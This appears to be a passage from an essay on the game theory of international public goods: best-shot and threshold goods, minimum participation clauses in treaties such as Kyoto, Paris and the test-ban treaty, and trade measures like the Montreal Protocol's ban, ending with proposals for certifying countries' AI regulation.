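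A and B are playing a game of chicken. If they choose at the same time and can't coordinate, there is a third equilibrium, in which A supplies the good with a probability of one in seven and B with a probability of two in five. In that case, 51 per cent of the time neither state supplies it, and 6 per cent of the time both do. A supplies less often than B even though it gains more, because each state's probability has to leave the other indifferent between supplying and waiting.

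In practice, states can also wait to see whether another state will supply the good. Bilodeau and Slivinski (1994), in *Toilet Cleaning and Department Chairing*, model the search for a volunteer as a war of attrition, in which everyone suffers until somebody volunteers. If the job is needed forever, any member of the group may volunteer. If the need ends at a known date, there is almost always only one reasonable outcome, in which a particular member volunteers immediately.

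To see why, suppose that the good in the example is useful for ten years and yields 1 a year to A, 0.7 to B and 0.4 to C. After about 1.4 years, B will no longer supply it, because B's remaining benefit would be less than the cost of 6. A is willing to supply it until year four. So once 1.4 years have passed, A knows that nobody else will act and supplies the good at once. B can foresee this, so it won't act shortly before that point either. A can foresee that too, and repeating this reasoning brings A's decision forward to the first day. Other things being equal, the volunteer is the one with the highest ratio of benefit to cost, the most impatience or the longest time to enjoy the good.

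This argument requires the states to know each other's costs and benefits. Bliss and Nalebuff had earlier studied groups whose members know only their own costs. Members with higher costs wait longer, so the member with the lowest cost eventually supplies the good, but only after a delay. If A and B hold out for three years, for example, the three states lose benefits of 6.3, which is more than the good costs.

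A state can also gain by committing itself early to doing nothing. If either A or B visibly rules itself out first, the other has to supply the good. A government can do this by never developing the necessary technology, since nobody can expect a country without rockets to deflect an asteroid.

In Resources' *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods*, Barrett imagines an asteroid that will hit the Earth in 25 years and almost certainly wipe out humanity. He concludes that a single country would pay to deflect it without international cooperation. The war of attrition model supports this conclusion, because the date is known, the stakes are enormous and governments know roughly who has the best rockets.

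Governments have less reason to hurry when nobody has yet found a dangerous asteroid. Marginal Revolution's *Asteroid Deflection as a Public Good* (2009) compares a person's lifetime risk of dying in an asteroid strike to that of dying in a commercial plane crash, and says we spend far less on preventing asteroid strikes than on preventing crashes. It also quotes a National Academies report, which found that the United States was then the only country with an active government programme to track hazardous objects. One country was supplying the good, as the theory predicts, though probably not enough of it. The United States went further in 2022, when NASA crashed its DART spacecraft into a small asteroid and shortened the asteroid's orbit around a larger one by about half an hour.

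Duplication wastes money only if the first effort is sure to work. If a deflection mission has a 90 per cent chance of success, an equally reliable, independent second mission cuts the chance of disaster from 10 per cent to 1 per cent. Vaccine research is similar. The American company Merck abandoned both of its COVID-19 vaccines in early 2021, when other companies' vaccines were already in use. Relying on the best-qualified team alone could have been a serious mistake. But an extra attempt benefits everyone while one state or company pays for it, so states may free ride on each other's backup efforts too.

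### What an agreement is for

A best-shot good doesn't need a treaty that punishes free riders, because one state can supply enough for all the others. An agreement can still help states choose the supplier, share the cost and spread the result.

**Choosing the supplier.** The state with the most to gain may not be able to supply the good at the lowest cost. Suppose B could supply it for 5 while A's cost is still 6. In Bilodeau and Slivinski's model, A would volunteer because it has the higher ratio of benefit to cost. If A instead pays B 5.5 to do the work, A nets 4.5 instead of 4 and B nets 7.5 instead of 7. Cornes and Hartley find that a payment can also determine which state supplies the good. In their example, two states each have an income of 8, and either might supply 4 units. If one gives the other 4 units of income, the recipient becomes the only possible supplier and provides 6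 units. The giver is then better off than if it had supplied the good itself, and the recipient is better off than if it had ridden free.

If the three states split the cost of 6 in proportion to their benefits, A pays 2.9, B pays 2 and C pays 1.1. That may be fair, but B and C would do better if A paid for everything. B has a reason to agree to the split as long as it might otherwise have to supply the good alone and net only 1. C will never be the supplier, so it has a reason to pay only if its money prevents a delay or improves the good.

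A supplier can sometimes keep others from using what it has made. The United States built the Global Positioning System (GPS), which Anomaly lists as a single best effort. Until 2000 it deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate, and other governments feared that it might withhold the service in a crisis. Russia, China and the European Union each have their own system. A credible promise of access to GPS might have made much of this duplication unnecessary and saved a lot of money.

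### When no single state will pay

If the good costs 12 instead of 6, no state will supply it alone, although it is worth 21 to the three together. A and B would gain from supplying it jointly, and so would A and C, but B and C would not, because it is worth only 11 to them together. Suppose each state makes a pledge and pays only if the pledges reach 12. Pledges of 6, 4 and 2 from A, B and C are an equilibrium, since a state that reduced its pledge would lose the good. Pledges of 8, 4 and 0 are also an equilibrium, with C riding free. So is no state pledging anything, which means the states have to coordinate.

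Barrett thinks countries will usually fund a best-shot good together when no single country would supply it alone. His chapter in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006) gives the examples of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and ITER, an experimental fusion reactor. Each was probably too expensive to be worthwhile for one country, and a group of countries agreed to fund it. These examples may make coordination look easier than it is, because projects that never found enough backers are harder to notice.

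Coordination is also less likely when the people who would benefit are poor. Barrett cites an estimate that in 2000 only a tenth of global research funds went to the nine-tenths of the disease burden that falls on the world's poorest people. Rich countries could promise to buy a vaccine for a tropical disease, but a company has to spend heavily to develop it first, and may doubt that governments will still pay enough once it exists.

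Small asteroids raise a similar problem. In early 2025, astronomers briefly estimated a 3 per cent chance that an asteroid called 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth in 2032, before further observations ruled it out. The asteroid was big enough to destroy a city but not to threaten humanity. The possible impact points ran from the eastern Pacific across northern South America and Africa to South Asia. The United States had the only tested method of deflection but little direct reason to use it, while most of the countries at risk could not have deflected the asteroid themselves. Barrett's confident prediction therefore applies much less to small asteroids, which hit more often, than to one that threatens everyone.

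### Discovery and application

The polio vaccines are another case in which a single country had enough reason to act. The March of Dimes, an American charity, funded both Jonas Salk's vaccine and Albert Sabin's. According to Barrett, the benefit to the United States alone exceeded the cost, and the rest of the world then used the vaccines.

Salk's vaccine came into use in 1955, yet polio is still endemic in two countries. Discovering a vaccine is a best-shot good, but eradicating the disease with it is a weakest-link good. Similarly, a method for making AI systems safe would protect people only where developers used it. Deflecting an asteroid requires no further action from others, because a successful mission protects everyone.

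Antibiotics also have two stages. One laboratory can discover a drug for the whole world, but bacteria may become resistant to it wherever doctors or farmers misuse it, and resistant strains then spread abroad. Barrett calls preventing resistance a weakest-link good, and quotes a World Health Organization warning that poor prescribing in *any* country threatens the drugs everywhere. It may be better described as a weaker-link good, since each country that prescribes carefully makes resistance less likely to develop, even if other countries do not.

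### Better-shot goods

In a better-shot good, the largest effort counts most but smaller ones also add something. Arce and Sandler give an example in which two states can each contribute up to 2 units, at a cost of 2 per unit:

| Units from first and second state | Benefit to each | First state nets | Second state nets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 and 1 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 and 0 | 7 | 3 | 7 |
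| 2 and 1 | 9 | 5 | 7 |
| 2 and 2 | 10 | 6 | 6 |

If the first state has contributed 1 unit of effort and the second none, another unit from the first raises the benefit by 3, compared with only 2 for a unit from the second. Efforts of 2 and 0 are an equilibrium, as are efforts of 2 and 1. The second state nets 7 either way, but the first gains 2 if the second helps, so the first could offer the second a small payment for helping.

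The states still have to decide who makes the larger effort. Arce and Sandler suggest that an institution could use a signal agreed in advance to assign the roles. In peacekeeping, the signal could be the location of the crisis, with Australia taking a larger part in the Pacific and NATO members in Europe. States may accept such a rule more easily before they know where the next crisis will be. Full participation isn't necessarily best. When Arce and Sandler add a third state, the group's net benefit is 22 if two states give 2 units each and the third gives nothing, but 21 if all three give 2.

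Unlike weakest-link equilibria, best-shot equilibria can survive small departures from the strict best-shot rule. Cornes and Hartley show that, for one common type of preferences, a better-shot game has the same equilibria as a best-shot game, apart from ties, once the largest effort has enough weight.

### When states disagree about the best effort

We have assumed so far that every state welcomes the good no matter who supplies it. In Bilodeau and Slivinski's model, states' preferences about how the volunteer does the job don't matter as long as everyone would still rather let somebody else do it. But suppose B would supply the good in a way that makes it worth only 3 to A instead of 10. A would rather pay 6 for its own version, because it would net 4 instead of 3, so it has a reason to act before B does. The two states then race to supply the good instead of waiting for each other.

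An asteroid mission could cause this kind of dispute. A push that was too weak might move the point of impact without making the asteroid miss the Earth. If 2024 YR4 had been heading for Mumbai, a failed attempt to save the city could have put Lagos in danger. Governments might disagree about which way to push, how much risk to accept, or whether to let a rival use a nuclear explosion, which a 1963 treaty bans in space. The astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned in 1994 that a country able to steer asteroids away from the Earth might be able to steer one towards it.

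Governments have already disagreed about what counts as supplying international security. Barrett describes the 1991 Gulf War as a public good, because a coalition restored Kuwait's sovereignty with UN Security Council authority and the political support of almost every country. In 2003, the United States and its allies presented their invasion of Iraq as another contribution to international security, while France, Germany and Russia opposed it as a threat to that security. Kaul, in *Providing (Contested) Global Public Goods*, notes that views often differ widely on how to build and maintain peace. *Lobotomizing the Defense Brain*, a paper on the economics of defence, questions the usual assumption that state-provided defence is always a good rather than a "bad".

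The maximum rule considers only the size of an effort, so it would count the 2003 invasion of Iraq as a large contribution to security. For states that expected the invasion to harm them, the problem was how to stop a supplier willing to act alone.

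## Threshold goods and minimum participation clauses

Some public goods appear only once enough states contribute. The standard model comes from Palfrey and Rosenthal (1984), in *Participation and the Provision of Discrete Public Goods*. Each player either makes a fixed contribution or makes none, so the outcome depends on the number of contributors. Suppose that four of ten states have to contribute, that the good is then worth 1 to every state, and that a contribution costs 0.4. A state's payoff depends on how many of the other nine contribute:

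| Other contributors | It contributes, no refund | It contributes, with refund | It doesn't contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 or 2 | −0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 4 or more | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 |

Without a refund, and if no state randomizes, either nobody contributes or exactly four states do. If nobody contributes, a state that contributed alone would lose 0.4. If four contribute, each nets 0.6 and would get 0 by stopping, because the other three can't supply the good. The remaining six get 1 and would each lose 0.4 by contributing, so a fifth contributor would drop out.

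All four contributors are pivotal, like the members of the stable climate coalition. But there are 210 ways to choose four states out of ten, and every state would rather be one of the six that contribute nothing.

States that can't agree on who should contribute may each decide at random whether to do so. In *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*, Nöldeke and Peña (2020) study the case where all players contribute with the same probability. They prove that a larger group is less likely to reach a fixed threshold, even in the best equilibrium of this kind. Each extra player gives the others another reason to rely on somebody else contributing. If two contributors are enough and the cost of contributing is a fifth of the benefit, their formulas give a 91 per cent chance of success in a group of four, 79 per cent in a group of ten and about 72 per cent in a very large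 group.

### What a refund changes

Now suppose that contributors get their money back if fewer than four states contribute. It is still an equilibrium for no state to contribute, but a weak one, because a state that contributes alone no longer loses anything. Economists call an equilibrium strict if every player would lose by changing its choice. Dufwenberg and Patel (2015), in *Reciprocity Networks and the Participation Problem*, restate Palfrey and Rosenthal's result that, with refunds, every strict equilibrium has exactly the number of contributors needed.

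Refunds don't remove all the bad outcomes, and they even add some, because one or two states can now make useless offers without losing anything. But Palfrey and Rosenthal find that when players randomize, each equilibrium without a refund has a counterpart with a refund in which more players contribute on average.

A refund protects a state from contributing in vain, but in the case shown in the table's last row, the state still does better by letting four others contribute. That case can't arise if the good needs all ten states. A state then never loses by offering to contribute, as long as it gets a refund when the others fall short.

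How much contributors know about each other's valuations also matters. Barbieri and Malueg (2019) give the example of homeowners who pledge money for a swimming pool and pay only if the pledges cover its cost. Efficient equilibria exist when the homeowners know how much each of them values the pool, but the results are less promising when each knows only their own valuation.

Dufwenberg and Patel look for a way to determine who contributes. They assume that extra contributors share the cost and that some players like to return kindness. In one of their examples, the good requires contributions from two of three players, and two of the players care strongly about treating each other well. The only strict equilibrium is for those two to contribute while the third free rides. In the same way, friendly states could end up supplying a good for an unfriendly one.

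### Thresholds in nature and thresholds in treaties

Some thresholds are natural, such as the size below which a fish stock may collapse or the temperature above which an ice sheet may become unstable. Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, finds that a treaty can easily keep countries from crossing such a threshold if they know where it lies and would lose far more by crossing it than they would spend to avoid it.

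He illustrates this with an experiment by Manfred Milinski and colleagues. Six players each received €40 and could give €0, €2 or €4 in each of ten rounds. If the group gave at least €120, everyone kept what they had left. Otherwise, each player had a 90 per cent chance of losing it all. The players couldn't communicate, and only five of the ten groups reached the target.

Barrett argues that a treaty would have solved their problem. If all six sign, each gives €20 and keeps €20. If one pulls out, the other five can cut their combined contribution from €100 to €84, because the leaver will still prefer to fill the gap. The leaver then pays €36 and keeps only €4, so nobody wants to leave.

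Uncertainty about the threshold can remove a state's incentive to contribute. Suppose ten states can each make a cut that costs 1, and a catastrophe would cost each of them 4. If they know that preventing the catastrophe takes ten cuts, a state that expects the other nine to cut will pay 1 to avoid losing 4. If the number needed is equally likely to be anything from one to ten, each cut lowers the chance of catastrophe by a tenth and is worth only 0.4 to the state that makes it. The good is then a summation good again, and a stable treaty would have three members.

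Higher stakes can reverse the effect. If each state would lose 12 in the catastrophe, a cut is worth 1.2 to the state that makes it, so every state will cut regardless of what the others do. McBride (2003) finds a similar pattern in Palfrey and Rosenthal's game, where more uncertainty about the threshold raises participation if the good is valuable enough and lowers it if its value is small.

Negotiators can also create a threshold by writing one into a treaty. They can choose any number, and everybody knows what it is. But falling short of it doesn't make the efforts of those who joined physically useless, as falling short of a natural threshold does. A fish stock that needs ten states to limit their catch will collapse if only nine do, but emissions cuts by nine states would still slow warming even if the climate treaty required ten members.

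### How a minimum participation clause works

A minimum participation clause makes a treaty's obligations binding only once a stated number or set of states has joined. A state that joins early therefore has no obligations under the treaty if the required states never join.

In the summation game, a cut costs a state 1 and is worth 0.3 to each of the ten states, and only four would join an ordinary treaty. Suppose instead that the treaty takes effect only if all ten join. If fewer than nine others have joined, a state that joins has no obligations and gets 0, the same as if it stayed out. If all nine others have joined, the state brings the treaty into force by joining and gets a net 2, but gets 0 if it stays out. Joining is therefore never worse than staying out, and it is better when all the others have joined.

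Once all ten are in, the clause also has to keep them there. If one state's exit releases the other nine, as Chander and Tulkens assumed, the leaver gets 0 instead of 2.7. The table compares three possible minimums:

| Minimum | Each member nets | Each outsider gets | A leaver gets if the clause holds | A leaver gets if the rest do what suits them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |
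| 7 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 0 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 2.0 | – | 0 | 2.7 |

*Minimum Participation Rules for the Provision of Public Goods* (Gerber, Neitzel and Wichardt, 2012) shows that if a treaty's minimum participation is high enough for members to gain from cutting, either exactly that many states join or the treaty doesn't come into force. With ten states, a minimum of seven therefore leaves them to argue over which three stay out. A minimum of ten avoids this argument because no state can free-ride.

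Most minimum participation clauses govern only how a treaty starts, so negotiators who want any member's exit to end the treaty have to add a separate rule. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty doesn't end merely because its membership falls below the number it needed to enter into force, unless the treaty provides otherwise. The Genocide Convention of 1948 has such a provision, and would lapse if withdrawals left it with fewer than sixteen parties.

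### Would nine states really do nothing?

Suppose nine states have joined and the tenth refuses. The doubt about Chander and Tulkens's assumption applies here too, because the nine would each give up 1.7 by respecting the clause. If they go ahead anyway, the tenth gets 2.7, so a state that foresees this will stay out.

Lowering the minimum to nine doesn't help, because eight states would also gain by going ahead. The same problem arises with every minimum above four. At a minimum of four, the threat to do nothing is genuine, because three states would each lose 0.1 by cutting. But four states would have joined without any clause.

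The IPCC, the UN's panel on climate science, made this objection in its Third Assessment Report of 2001. It accepted that a threat to do nothing could persuade countries to join, but judged that in the vast majority of cases the threat would not be credible. It added that treaties usually have more members than the minimum they require. In those treaties no single member is pivotal, so the clause can't deter free riding.

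The objection is much weaker for a weakest-link good, or for one whose natural threshold matches the number in the clause. If the good needs ten states, nine gain nothing by going ahead, so everyone can believe that they won't. The clause then reassures each state. In the weakest-link game with nine partners, a state had to think each partner about 93 per cent reliable before it risked a full effort. If nobody has to act until all ten have joined, a state no longer needs to worry that a partner won't sign, though it still has to worry that one will sign and then do too little.

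Gerber and colleagues tested three minimum participation rules on 196 students in groups of four. In each of ten rounds, every player had 20 units, and each unit given to the public good returned 0.4 units to everyone in the group. Players first decided whether to join an agreement that would make its members give all 20 units. One rule required all four players to join, and another required at least three. Under the third rule, all four had to join at first, but if that failed, there was a second sign-up in which three were enough.

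| | All four required | All four, then three | Three required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds with an agreement | 57% | 53% | 44% |
| Rounds with a four-member agreement | 57% | 35% | 9% |
| Average contribution out of 20 | 13.6 | 12.4 | 9.3 |

A lower minimum produced smaller agreements and didn't increase their number. Players were more willing to join when the agreement needed all of them.

The version with a fallback comes closest to a clause that states expect to relax. It produced fewer full agreements than the strict version, as the objection implies, though the evidence for this difference is weak and average contributions were not significantly lower. The strict version can't show whether states would keep to a strict clause, because the experimenters enforced it, so three willing players could not form their own agreement after the fourth refused.

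### Reasons to believe the threat

Reputation is one possible reason for the nine to refuse to go ahead without the tenth. Barrett (1999), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, notes that a state which breaks its treaty commitments may find it harder to enter later agreements. States that often negotiate treaties with strict minimums might also not want to be known for giving in. But nine states that go ahead without the tenth break no promise, and most observers would probably praise them. Finus (2004), in *Modesty Pays*, doubts that concern for reputation is strong enough to overcome self-interest even for states that stay out of a treaty, and cites the American withdrawal from the Kyoto Protocol.

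I think the difficulty of renegotiating is a better reply. Nine governments that want to replace the clause have to agree on a new text and take it back to their parliaments, and some may use the opportunity to reopen other terms. Suppose the treaty would run for twenty years and cuts are worth the same whenever they are made. If the nine would need more than about five years to start again without the tenth, the tenth state would lose more by holding out than it would gain.

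The threat can also work without being certain. If the tenth state holds out, it gets 2.7 if the others go ahead and 0 if they don't, compared with 2 if it joins. It should therefore hold out only if it thinks the chance of the others going ahead is above 74 per cent, so a one-in-three chance of collapse is enough to make it join. But the treaty fails if even one of the ten holds out because it wrongly expects the others to go ahead.

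States could also make their promises conditional without an all-or-nothing minimum. *Combating climate change with matching-commitment agreements* examines a scheme in which each country first promises to match some share of the others' cuts. If all ten states in the example promised to match each other one for one, a single cut would set off nine more, and the state that cut first would receive a benefit of 3 at a cost of 1. The paper proves that such matching lowers emissions and raises welfare, but only for two countries and on the assumption that they keep their promises. So this scheme also depends on states keeping promises they may later regret.

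### The number that states would choose

So far the minimum has been set outside the game. In *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties* (2003, published in a journal in 2009), Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice let the countries choose it. In their model, countries first set the minimum, then decide whether to sign, and finally choose their emissions. In equilibrium they pick a minimum that binds, and some but not all of them form a coalition. Gerber and colleagues add that the countries choose the minimum by unanimous vote, and that for some payoffs they require every country to sign.

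The result helps explain why governments that don't intend to sign a treaty still agree to a high minimum. In the ten-state example, a state that is sure it will stay outside gets 1.2 from a treaty of four members and 2.7 from a treaty of nine, so it prefers a minimum of nine. A state that is sure it will be a member prefers ten. A state that expects to be chosen at random as a member or an outsider also prefers ten, because its average payoff is a fifth of the number of members.

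Carraro and colleagues show that states have reasons to adopt a demanding clause. They assume that the clause binds once chosen, so they don't answer the objection that states would abandon it later.

### Clauses in real treaties

Gerber and colleagues cite a survey by Samuel Rutz which found that hardly any international environmental treaty lacks a minimum participation requirement. Yet *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (2015) notes that little is known about how well these clauses promote cooperation. Four well-known treaties have quite different ones:

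| Treaty | Adopted | What it needed to enter into force | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol, on the ozone layer | 1987 | 11 ratifications, covering two-thirds of 1986 world consumption of the controlled chemicals | January 1989 |
| Kyoto Protocol, on greenhouse gases | 1997 | 55 parties, including industrialised countries with 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions | February 2005 |
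| Paris Agreement, on climate change | 2015 | 55 parties, with 55% of global greenhouse gas emissions | November 2016 |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | 1996 | All 44 states on a list | Not in force |

Nearly every state in the world eventually joined the Montreal Protocol and the Paris Agreement. Membership would have stopped at the minimum if these clauses held members in by making each one necessary to keep the treaty in force. The United States has also left the Paris Agreement twice, and the agreement stayed in force both times. The clauses seem to have reassured early members that they wouldn't be acting alone. Other features of the treaties must explain why the rest joined, such as the Montreal Protocol's restrictions on trade with outsiders.

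Kyoto's clause did make one state, Russia, pivotal. The protocol had only 22 parties by January 2000, according to Barrett, and the United States rejected it in 2001. The United States had produced about 36 per cent of the emissions that counted towards the minimum, and Russia about 17 per cent. The other states together could reach only about 47 per cent, which was below the minimum, so after the American refusal the protocol could not enter into force without Russia.

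Russia did not ratify the Kyoto Protocol until November 2004. That May, the European Union had agreed terms for Russia's entry to the World Trade Organization, and President Vladimir Putin had said that this would help the protocol's chances of ratification. A minimum participation clause can thus give a state a reason to join, but it also lets that state ask for something in return.

The Paris Agreement met its minimum participation requirement in less than a year. Each party sets its own emissions target, so a government risked little by joining early. A fast start may therefore be better evidence that a treaty requires little than that its negotiators chose the minimum well.

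### Counting states or naming them

The test-ban treaty cannot take effect until 44 listed countries ratify it. These countries took part in the final negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors. Any one of them can block the treaty from taking effect, and nine ratifications are missing. India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States signed but have not ratified, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. In 1996, India objected to being listed because it had already said it would not sign.

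A requirement that every state on a list ratify is much harder to meet than a requirement that a minimum number do. If each of 44 states independently has a 95 per cent chance of ratifying, the chance that all of them do is about 10 per cent, while the chance that at least 40 do is about 93 per cent.

But the four missing states could be the ones that matter most. About 178 states have ratified the test ban, so almost any clause based on a count would have brought it into force long ago. It would have bound nearly every state, but not seven of the nine that have nuclear weapons. Whether that would have been better depends on how the benefits of a test ban add up. If each state that gives up testing makes the world somewhat safer, a partial ban is worth having. If one state's tests would soon lead its rivals to test, the treaty's list of required states should include those states, though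 it's harder to see why it should include Egypt.

While waiting for the treaty to enter into force, the signatories have built most of a planned network of 337 monitoring stations and laboratories. For more than 25 years after India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, North Korea was the only country to test one. As the credibility objection predicts, states that want the good provide much of it anyway, and the holdouts benefit without ratifying. However, on-site inspections can't begin until the treaty enters into force, so the clause still denies every state something of value.

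Requiring every relevant state to ratify a treaty before it takes effect can work in a small group with similar interests. Gerber and colleagues give the example of the convention on the marine environment of the north-east Atlantic, which all the countries bordering that sea had to ratify. Governments signed it in 1992, and it took effect in 1998.

Shares of emissions or consumption offer a middle course, because they give weight to large states without naming them. But the required share determines whether any state has a veto. Under Kyoto's rule, the protocol could enter into force if either the United States or Russia stayed out, but not if both did. Under the Paris rule, China had about 20 per cent of the emissions that counted and the United States about 18 per cent, so the agreement could have entered into force even if both had stayed out.

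Negotiators can also combine the methods by naming the few states whose absence would defeat a treaty's purpose and requiring a minimum number of others. The test ban treaty could have required ratification by the nuclear-armed states and any thirty others. That would have removed Egypt's and Iran's vetoes, but the treaty would still need ratification by the United States, China and Russia.

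## Technology standards and trade measures that reward joining

Suppose ten states can each adopt a technical standard. Adopting costs a state 2 and earns it 0.5 for each other adopter, because its goods can then enter that adopter's market. If k other states adopt, a state nets 0.5k − 2 by adopting and 0 by staying out.

| Other adopters | 0 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net payoff from adopting | −2 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

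There are two stable outcomes, no adoption and full adoption. If no state has adopted, the first to do so would lose 2. If all have adopted, each nets 2.5 and would get 0 by dropping out. The tipping point is four other adopters, at which a state is indifferent between adopting and not. If only three states have adopted, each has two fellow adopters, nets −1 and would do better to quit. If six have adopted, each nets 0.5 and a seventh would net 1, and each new adopter makes joining more attractive to the next.

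In the climate game, by contrast, a state loses 0.7 by cutting emissions no matter how many others do. The standard also requires much less trust than a weakest-link good. A state gains on average by adopting the standard if each of the other nine states is more than 44 per cent likely to adopt it, compared with a threshold of about 93 per cent for the weakest-link good.

In a slide presentation on climate policy, Barrett argues that the international system is very bad at enforcement and very good at coordination, so negotiators should look for ways to turn enforcement problems into coordination problems.

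### Linking trade to a public good

Trade measures can reward countries for joining an agreement. Two countries can sustain free trade because each can answer the other's tariff with one of its own. But nobody can withhold a cooler climate from a single free rider, so Barrett and Dannenberg examine what they call a coercive trade agreement, whose members supply a public good, trade freely with each other and put tariffs on everyone else. The economist William Nordhaus had proposed such a "climate club" in 2015.

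Their model can be added to the ten-state climate game. Suppose a state gains 0.05 from each tariff it imposes and loses 0.2 from each tariff on its goods, so two states that tax each other's goods each lose 0.15. The table shows what a state gains or loses by joining.

| Others that have joined | No trade link | Trade link, outsiders don't retaliate | Trade link, outsiders retaliate |
|---|---|---|---|
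| 0 | −0.7 | −0.25 | −2.05 |
| 2 | −0.7 | 0.05 | −1.45 |
| 5 | −0.7 | 0.5 | −0.55 |
| 7 | −0.7 | 0.8 | 0.05 |
| 9 | −0.7 | 1.1 | 0.65 |

If outsiders don't retaliate, a country gains by joining once two others have joined. If they do retaliate, it gains only once seven others have joined, because an early member gives up free trade with every country still outside. Nordhaus assumed that all countries would agree beforehand not to retaliate. Barrett and Dannenberg doubt that countries would keep such a promise, since fear of retaliation normally stops them from imposing tariffs.

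With retaliation, the tipping point is always more than half the states, so a state that doesn't know what the others will do is safer outside. An agreement that stalls can also do harm. With five members and five outsiders, each member would be 0.25 worse off than with no agreement. If the trade at stake is worth too little compared with the gain from free riding, the linked game is still a prisoners' dilemma.

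Barrett and Dannenberg tested two ways of deciding whether to link the issues. Under one rule, a single player's vote was enough to make the whole group play the linked game. Under the other, the link took effect only if the number of players voting for it passed the tipping point. Groups attempted linkage more often under the first rule but coordinated less successfully. The second rule left players better off overall, especially when the gains from trade were relatively small.

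However, a state can join an agreement without supplying the good. Barrett points out that trade sanctions can turn participation into a coordination game while the underlying problem remains a prisoners' dilemma. A member that secretly failed to cut its emissions would keep its market access and save 0.7. Trade measures therefore work best when other states can easily see whether a member, or its product, complies.

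### Oil tankers

After a tanker unloads, some oil clings to its tanks. Captains used to fill some of the empty tanks with seawater for ballast, wash out the others, and pump the oily water into the sea before reaching port. Mitchell (1995), in *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean*, estimates this residue at about 0.4 per cent of the cargo, or 400 tons on an average voyage. Tankers were discharging a million tons or more each year.

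Governments first tried to restrict the discharges. Under MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, a captain may leave no visible oil within 50 miles of a coast, release no more than 60 litres a mile elsewhere, and discharge no more than 1/15,000 of the ship's cargo capacity on a ballast voyage. The last limit lets the average tanker discharge less than 7 of its 400 tons, so full compliance would have almost ended the problem.

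Few governments were both able and willing to enforce these limits. Patrol aircraft could spot oil near a coast, but only the state where the ship was registered could prosecute a breach of the 60-litre limit. Many of those states had shipping industries to protect. Inspectors in oil-exporting ports could tell that a tanker arriving with clean tanks had dumped its oil, but their governments had little reason to turn customers away.

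MARPOL also regulates how owners build and equip tankers. Large tankers built after 1982 must have ballast tanks that never hold oil, and equipment for washing the cargo tanks with crude oil instead of water. Older ones need at least one of the two. An inspector in any port can check for these features, and the port state can detain a ship that lacks the required ones.

The equipment rule required separate ballast tanks, which added $5 million to the price of a tanker and $1,500 to the cost of each voyage. Careful handling of the oil, by contrast, could save $17,000 a voyage. Most shipping states objected to the equipment rule but agreed to it, largely to avoid an American proposal for double hulls, which would have cost even more.

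Yet owners complied with the equipment rule far more often. *Regime design matters* (Mitchell 1994) compares the two rules in the same countries over the same period. Both gave the industry strong financial reasons to cheat, so Mitchell attributes the difference in compliance to the rules' design. The equipment rule made violations easy to see and sanctions credible, and Mitchell adds that it cost governments little to apply.

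Barrett treats the tanker standard as a tipping game. A tanker earns nothing unless it can unload, so each coastal state that turns away substandard ships makes the required equipment more valuable to every owner. Refusing entry also benefits the coastal state directly by keeping those ships away from its beaches. A large importer can start the process alone. The U.S. Coast Guard assessed a plan to extend its rules on separate ballast tanks to foreign tankers using American ports.

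The standard didn't end deliberate pollution. More than a decade after MARPOL came into force, the OECD cited an estimate that ships' routine illegal discharges each year came to more than eight times the oil spilled by the *Exxon Valdez* in 1989. A port can inspect how a ship is built, but it can't check everything the crew does at sea.

### The Montreal Protocol's trade ban

The Montreal Protocol's members agreed to cut their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals then common in refrigerators and aerosol cans, and to ban CFC trade with non-members. Non-members could still trade with each other, but they had fewer trading partners each time a country joined. Barrett and Dannenberg say that this created a tipping point and that the minimum participation clause helped countries get past it. They cite a 2015 study by Wagner, which found that early ratifications caused other countries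 to ratify. Chapin, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Earth stewardship*, also credit part of the protocol's success to the threat of trade limits.

Members had good reasons to carry out the threat. If they had cut their own production while factories moved to countries outside the treaty, they would have paid for the cuts and got little protection for the ozone layer. Their chemical companies were switching to substitutes and didn't want to compete with cheap imported CFCs. CFCs were also a small part of world trade and the largest producers joined early, so the ban cost members little and outsiders had few ways to retaliate. A carbon tariff would affect many more goods and give large exporters a stronger reason to retaliate.

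Customs officers could recognise a shipment of CFCs, or a refrigerator that contained them. The parties also considered banning goods that were made with CFCs but didn't contain them, such as circuit boards cleaned with a CFC solvent, but concluded in 1993 that this wasn't feasible.

Some poor countries also needed money to join. In the ten-state standards example, a state with an adoption cost of 5 instead of 2 would lose 0.5 by adopting even if all the others had. Its adoption is worth 0.5 to each of the other nine, so they could pay it 1 to join and still come out ahead. China and India joined the protocol only after its members agreed in 1990 to create a fund for developing countries. Barrett argues that with these payments, the enforcement problem became getting rich countries to pay for cuts elsewhere instead of getting them to cut their own emissions.

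Standards for AI would need similar conditions. Other states must be able to check compliance by inspecting the product or something else. They must be able to deny access to those who don't comply, without hurting themselves so much that the threat isn't credible. And enough of the market must adopt the standards early, which may take only a few large states.

### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) contains the most detailed proposal of this kind. It proposes an International AI Organization to certify that a country's AI regulation meets minimum international standards. National regulators would still deal with the companies, which should ease fears that foreign inspectors might steal company secrets. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also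 refuse to sell those countries specialised chips.

Certification makes a country's compliance easier to check, because a customs officer can look it up on a list. But the officer also has to know whether a product's supply chain includes AI from an uncertified country, and a car part designed with the help of such AI looks like any other car part. The proposed ban on goods made with CFCs failed because of the same difficulty. Banning all goods from uncertified countries would be easier to enforce, but it would cost members much more and invite retaliation.

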